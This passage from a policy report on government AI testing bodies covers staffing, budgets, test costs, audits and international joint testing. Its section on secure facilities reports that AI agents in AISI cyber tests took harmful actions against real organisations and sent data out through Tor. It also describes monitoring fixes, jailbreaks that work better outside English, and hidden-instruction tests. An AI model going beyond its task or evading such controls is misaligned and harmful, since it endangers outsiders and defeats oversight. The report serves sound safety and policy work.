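| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The allowance accounts for almost all of the pay gap between technical and other staff. The AI Security Institute's advert for a *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, a policy job, offers £40,415 to £48,620, close to the base salary of a Level 3 engineer. At the top of the scale, a researcher can earn £145,000, while the salary range for the institute's director starts at £100,000. Some managers may resent earning less than the people they manage, but a government that rules this out will struggle to hire good AI engineers.

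Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI pays less than private companies, even with the allowance. It offers other attractions, such as influence on government, freedom to publish, and access to several companies' unreleased models. That access depends on the developers and the US government, so an interruption like the one in September 2026 could hurt recruitment as well as testing.

The clearest public evidence of turnover concerns AISI's leaders. By November 2026 its careers page described Irving as "Former Chief Scientist" and Gal as "Former Research Director". In June it advertised both co-leader posts, less than a year after Adam Beaumont became director, though one of those posts may have been new. Some experience has stayed within government. Oliver Ilott, who led AISI in 2024, was by then the senior official in charge of emerging technology and AI at its parent department.

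The hiring rules cause some turnover, since the commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". A testing body should therefore expect the person who built a simulated network to leave before the network is out of date. For every important test, it needs written instructions and a second person who has run the test. It also needs conflict-of-interest rules, because AISI recruits from the companies whose models it tests. At the least, new staff could declare any shares they hold and not work on their former employer's models for a year.

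Reorganisation can also be disruptive. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, and was setting up a combined department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who expected the change to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI" and equated to three generations of frontier models.

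### Budgets and computing

A November 2026 Associated Press (AP) story, carried by ABC News, reported that the American centre's funding was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. That implies AISI receives roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year. The table compares the available figures.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £60 million a year (implied, November 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
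| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical (June 2026) | "Tiny", according to the AP (November 2026) | More than 140 planned (May 2024) |
| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 for most technical offers (undated advert) | US federal pay rules | EU staff rules |
| Leadership | Both co-leader posts advertised (June 2026) | No permanent leader (November 2026) | n/a |

These figures are not fully comparable. The EU AI Office enforces a law and promotes AI research, so only some of its staff examine models. AISI also spends money on things other than testing. Its Alignment Project, for example, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against turning AISI into a research funder because they consider its technical staff its most critical asset and worry about overstretching them.

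In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by about two-thirds if spread over three years, or triple it if provided in a single year. AISI may not be able to hire specialists as quickly as its budget grows, particularly if the new laboratory is recruiting the same biologists.

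Computing is harder to compare because AISI promises recruits "ample compute" without giving an amount. When it tests a closed model, the developer's servers do most of the calculation, but a team that wants to run or retrain a large open-weight model needs powerful machines of its own. Public supercomputers can help. The annual report of the technology department, DSIT, lists the July 2025 launch of one, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol.

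An American team has to be much more selective. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. But CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so a small budget has not prevented useful work.

### CAISSI's independence

The AP story describes staffing problems at the centre that are more urgent than its budget. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the parent agency, has also been the centre's acting director. Other staff have left.

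The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. The centre and AISI released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, but in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer can benefit from a credible outside test, especially a voluntary one. NIST still issues draft guidance, but a hospital or a foreign government would most want to see the missing findings about particular models.

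The AP's account of informal reporting to the White House came from two anonymous former officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, gives more detail about what is probably the same arrangement. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the White House's science and technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

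A White House official told The Information that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, since the centre has a role in the government's framework for testing models before release, and its results must reach decision-makers in time to be useful. Supporters of the move also think it could bring the centre more money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to President Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

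Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cyber security and biological weapons, or soften findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

A tester can be close to political leaders and still be trustworthy. AISI advertises its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and it has no more legal independence than CAISI. In 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, partly to make it more independent. Two years later, AISI still has no legal power to demand models.

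The more important difference is that AISI publishes many of its results, including an embarrassing report on its own security failure. The AP compares model testing with car safety, where a US government agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data. A carmaker that disliked a result would struggle to get the agency to change it quietly. When a testing body publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its findings changed before reaching the minister.

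Some secrecy is necessary, but CAISSI could publish which models it has tested, when it tested them and its general conclusions without revealing anything hazardous. It could also commit to a publication date before each test begins, so that outsiders would notice if a report were missing.

### What one test costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in model use, or roughly £1,500 at October's exchange rate, with a median of $168 per run. Building the network took five months.

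AISI has not published the size of the team that built it, so the calculation below assumes four people at the middle of Level 5. Each earns £110,000 a year, and AISI contributes £17,900 to each pension. The calculation also assumes that three people at the same level spend three weeks running the test, reading the records and writing the report.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the network | 4 people × 5 months | £213,000 |
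| Running and reporting the test | 3 people × 3 weeks | £22,000 |
| Model use | 12 runs × $168 | £1,500 |

On these assumptions, model use is less than 1% of the total. Even a single engineer at the bottom of the pay scale would cost about £32,000 over five months, or 21 times as much as the model use. The staff costs are too low because they leave out employers' taxes, offices, and the work of the security firm SpecterOps and the NCSC. The calculation also leaves out the servers that ran the network, for which AISI has not published a cost.

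Reusing the network makes each test cheaper. If AISI tested ten models on Zero Energy, building it would cost £21,300 per model. Staff would still cost almost 30 times as much as model use. But a simulated network eventually stops being useful, and two models already beat Zero Energy every time.

Computing is a larger expense in other tests. The 300 failed runs needed to show that a success rate is below 1% would cost about £96,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price, or 41% of the staff costs above. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A finance ministry should therefore not conclude from the Zero Energy figures that it can cut the computing budget. Stopping the runs early to save a few hundred pounds would make little sense after spending so much on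 staff.

### Secure test facilities

A testing body needs a secure facility to protect things that others would like to steal, such as access to unreleased models with their safeguards off. It also needs one to stop the models from harming anyone outside, which AISI failed to do in July 2026.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases this was because an alert person had noticed something wrong rather than because a technical barrier had stopped the agent.

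The nine runs by Mythos 5 were 21% of its total, but this is not a reliable estimate of how likely the model is to misbehave in another test. Most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left online. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

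The agents used the internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. None of them broke out of their sandbox or tried to. AISI had accepted the risk of giving agents this access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Mistakes in the task partly explain the misbehavior. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Checking that a task has a legitimate solution is therefore a safety measure as well as a way to get accurate scores.

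On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on Saturday 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC warned that detection after the event "will not be enough" (Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

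AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. It continued some other work, including a test of OpenAI's Astra in early September. In the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing after making three main changes, with help from the NCSC:

- **Internet access.** AISI has tightened the controls on what agents can reach. In its incident report, it had promised to make staff justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.
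- **Monitoring.** AISI now monitors tests while they run. The aim is to flag or block an action outside the task before it does damage.
- **Test design.** AISI has changed how it designs tests and the environments they run in. Designers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do.

These changes make the tests somewhat less realistic. An agent without internet access cannot look up a new software flaw, as a criminal's agent could, so its score may be too low. A testing body can reduce this problem by keeping copies of common hacking tools and security documents inside the sealed environment. A monitor that is too strict can also spoil a test by blocking a legitimate attack on the simulated network, so the team has to try the monitor on harmless runs first.

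Long tests also need supervision at night and at weekends. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time staff. Five staff at Level 3 would cost about £410,000 a year, nearly twice the estimated cost of building Zero Energy. A smaller institute could instead pause its riskiest tests outside working hours, or let an automatic monitor stop a run and leave it for someone to review in the morning. Either way, someone who isn't waiting for the result should decide whether to restart the test.

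AISI also asked METR for an independent review and began checking its older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Other testing bodies that gave agents open internet access could usefully do the same, since AISI says its settings were common practice at the time.

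## Borrowing capacity from other governments and private assessors

Few governments can afford a testing team like AISI's. A country of eight million people might have a national cyber agency of 120 staff, none of whom has tested an AI model, yet its hospitals would face the same ransomware gangs as Britain's. Its government could get evidence about AI models in five main ways without building an institute, but each would include something the government couldn't check for itself.

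| Source of evidence | What the country gets | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Another government's results | Findings about models it has no access to | Whether the test was sound, and what the other government left out |
| Joint testing | Practice, and results it helped to produce | What unreleased models can do |
| Shared software | A free, working way to run tests | Whether the tests cover the danger it cares about |
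| Contracts with private evaluators | Specialists for as long as it needs them | The quality of their work, unless its own staff can repeat part of it |
| Audits that developers pay for | Evidence about a company's internal controls, at no public cost | Whether the auditor avoided or softened bad news |

A country that relies on outside assessors still needs a few people who can judge their work. Five specialists on AISI's Level 5 pay would cost about £640,000 a year, including pensions. They could check a contractor by asking it to test an open-weight model for which AISI has already published a result. If the two results differ greatly, the contractor has to explain why.

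### Why another government's number may mislead

In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

The teams shared their code and records and found the cause. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software extracted the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

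The American and British teams deliberately used different methods on a reading test. The American team wrote more detailed instructions and told the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 73.3 with the British team's basic instructions. Both scores are valid, but they measure the model's performance under different conditions.

A government that receives only a score could not detect either kind of difference, so it should also ask for the instructions, settings and some transcripts. For tests of dangerous abilities, the other government may refuse because the tasks are secret. The borrowing government can then ask for one retired task and repeat it on an open-weight model.

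### The international network and its joint tests

The mathematics exercise was a pilot for what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

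| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, Britain, Singapore | Mainly Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated part | Singapore (leaks and fraud); Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for each part, unnamed |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests in ten languages | Leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking challenges |
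| Main finding | Small differences in method change scores | Safeguards are slightly weaker outside English | Agents often act unsafely, and AI judges miss some of it |

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safety in every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In languages including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. A country that relies on English-language tests from abroad would miss this.

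In the third exercise, agents had to refuse malicious requests, ignore hidden instructions and handle private data carefully. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Some failures were not dangerous, because in some tasks an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use its tools. With 156 tasks per language and a single run of each, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

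The Canadian team's results in Farsi show why it helps to have native speakers read the transcripts. Instructions hidden in harmless tasks succeeded less often in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that this was because the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, not because they were safer. It expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

Two AI judges also marked the agents' work. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one disagreed with human markers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and that the judges were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

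The hacking part exposed faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file or a service error, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Some of the findings are also out of date. Doubling the computing budget hardly helped these two models, but AISI later found that newer models make good use of a larger budget.

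A country can take part in these exercises without having an institute. Australia joined the second with researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia set up its own institute later. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise. The imagined country could contribute its language and a few staff. The staff would learn how tests go wrong, but not whether a forthcoming closed model can take over a hospital's network, because the exercises mostly used public tasks and aimed to improve methods. The United States, where most of the leading closed models come from, did not take part in the second or third exercise.

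### Britain's agreements with Australia and Germany

Agreements between two governments can provide for closer cooperation than the network does. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, according to AISI. Britain's 2026 agreements with Australia and Germany are more modest.

Britain and Australia signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 May. Their institutes will share information about AI capabilities and do joint research, and may exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain will therefore probably supply most of the expertise at first.

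On 8 June, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI safety and security institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Three weeks later, Germany and Britain said in a joint statement that they would share advice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). The two governments also acknowledged the EU AI Office's powers under EU law, which a German institute cannot waive.

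Neither government's account of the Australian agreement mentions access to unreleased models, and neither does the German statement. Britain may not be free to offer it, since its own access depends on developers and on the US government, which interrupted that access for more than two weeks in autumn 2026. Still, after AISI tested Claude Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

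### Assessing a country's own position

A country needs to know what it lacks before it decides what to borrow. In March 2026, the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at the University of Oxford published a tool for this, *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, which has 59 indicators in ten areas. The centre developed the indicators over two years with more than 200 experts and tried them out in three countries.

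| Area | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | 8 | National risk assessment, budgets and responsibilities |
| Incident prevention and response | 5 | Response teams, crisis plans and information sharing |
| Legislation and law enforcement | 6 | Cybercrime laws, and the skills of police and courts |
| Regulation | 5 | Rules for critical infrastructure, and regulators' skills |
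| Standards and marketplace | 7 | Standards, security products, insurance and research |
| Organisational practices | 8 | Procurement, unapproved AI tools and security controls |
| Awareness and behaviour | 8 | What leaders, staff and the public know and do |
| Trust in digital services | 3 | Disinformation, public confidence and ways to report harm |
| Education and training | 6 | Schools, degrees and professional courses |
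| Defence and intelligence | 3 | Military uses of AI, and civil–military cooperation |

The next table applies five of the indicators to the imagined country. The metric has no scoring scale, so the officials use their own.

| Indicator | What officials find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Incident response has the resources to manage AI risks | The national response team works only in office hours | Not met |
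| 23. The country has considered its dependence on foreign AI and on a few suppliers | Four of its five hospital groups use products built on the same American model, and no ministry knew | Not met |
| 24. Regulators have the skills to oversee AI security | The health regulator has one AI specialist, on loan until March | Partly met |
| 35. Organisations check the security of AI products they buy | The standard contract asks for a certificate but no hijacking tests | Partly met |
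| 59. Civil and defence bodies cooperate formally | The cyber agency and the army signed an agreement last year | Met |

The contract is the easiest problem to fix, since the cyber agency could rewrite it in a few weeks. The dependence on one model matters more, because a single jailbreak or a sudden loss of access could affect four hospital groups at once. The metric has no weights, so officials have to judge for themselves which problems matter most.

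No indicator covers whether a country can get access to a model, test it or check someone else's test. A country could meet all 59 and still have to rely on another government's claims about a new model. Some indicators are easy to meet. Three, on incident response, awareness campaigns and education, require only that someone has given "consideration" to using AI, so a country that considered it and decided against it might still meet them. Few indicators measure results, such as how many days hospitals take to install an urgent update.

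The imagined country could also ask who would test a new open-weight model for it within a week, and which published results it has repeated.

### The auditors that American developers will hire

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The deadlines came in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review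 compliance.

The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. If each company writes its own standards, the auditors may check only that it follows rules it chose. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit.

An audit also covers different things from AISI's tests. An auditor might establish that a company's monitoring team reads every alert within an hour, which no outside test of the model could show, but might never find out whether the model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

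Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check her claim against the accord.

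### When the assessed company pays

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. If it reports a serious problem in the first year and loses the contract, it gives up the remaining $8 million. It can avoid this without lying by agreeing to leave the riskiest model out of the audit, then writing an accurate and favourable report on the rest. The conflict of interest is worse if the auditor also helped design the controls it is assessing.

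Competition among auditors can add to the pressure, because a developer may prefer a quick, cheap audit. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor warns that careless firms can undercut those that do the work properly.

**Accreditation** is the most common remedy. An outside body checks that assessors are competent and impartial, as already happens in financial auditing and cyber security. This should keep out the worst assessors, but developers still choose and pay the ones they use.

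Britain is moving in this direction. The UK government's 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* considered three ways to improve quality, including professional certification for individual assessors. The government has promised a code of ethics and a description of the access assessors need. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on professional standards, while AISI and the National Physical Laboratory work on measurement. Burges Salmon reports that an £11 million fund will support research, prototypes and pilot projects. The fund is meant to produce better methods and does not pay for audits, so it does not reduce the conflict of interest.

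Under **random assignment**, a public body would draw each developer's auditor from an approved list. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

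The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of random assignment alone. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than repeating an audit of an AI company. Few firms can audit a frontier developer, and a random draw might pick one that also works for a competitor.

**Public funding** removes the developer's control over paying auditors. Auditing the six companies at $2 million each would cost $12 million a year, more than the whole budget of the US government's AI testing centre. A levy on developers could cover this without giving any of them a say in who gets the money. But a government can also want a particular result, so publicly funded auditors would need the right to publish their findings.

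Paying for audits through a levy and assigning auditors at random from an accredited list would deal with most of the conflict of interest, and it resembles what worked in Gujarat. The accord requires none of these measures. The imagined country cannot impose them on American companies, but when its hospitals buy a product, they can ask for the full audit report, including what the auditor left out and who chose the auditor.

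### Should a public institute also build up an assurance industry?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer count on getting models to test before release, so it should also help British firms become trusted assessors. AISI's free software would lower these firms' costs, and AISI could set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service, UKAS, would then certify the firms that meet those requirements, giving hospitals and power companies a list of reliable suppliers.

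They also see an economic opportunity. AI assurance already adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, and the government has estimated that this could reach almost £20 billion by 2030 with the right support. That estimate comes from a department that wants the industry to grow. The practical need for private assessors is easier to defend, since AISI could never assess every AI product that British hospitals buy.

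AISI has good reasons to stay focused on pre-release testing. Very few organisations get access to unreleased models with their safeguards off, and AISI often has less than a week with them. An engineer who spends that week advising an assurance firm can't make up the lost test later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the new role would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit. An institute that promotes an industry may also find it harder to criticise a bad assessor.

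AISI can probably do the parts of both jobs that need few extra resources. It already maintains its software for its own use, and it could give retired tests to private firms. BCS and UKAS can handle certification without taking researchers away from work on a new model.

The imagined country has no early access to protect, so its five specialists would achieve more by helping local firms test the email agents and medical software that its hospitals are about to buy.
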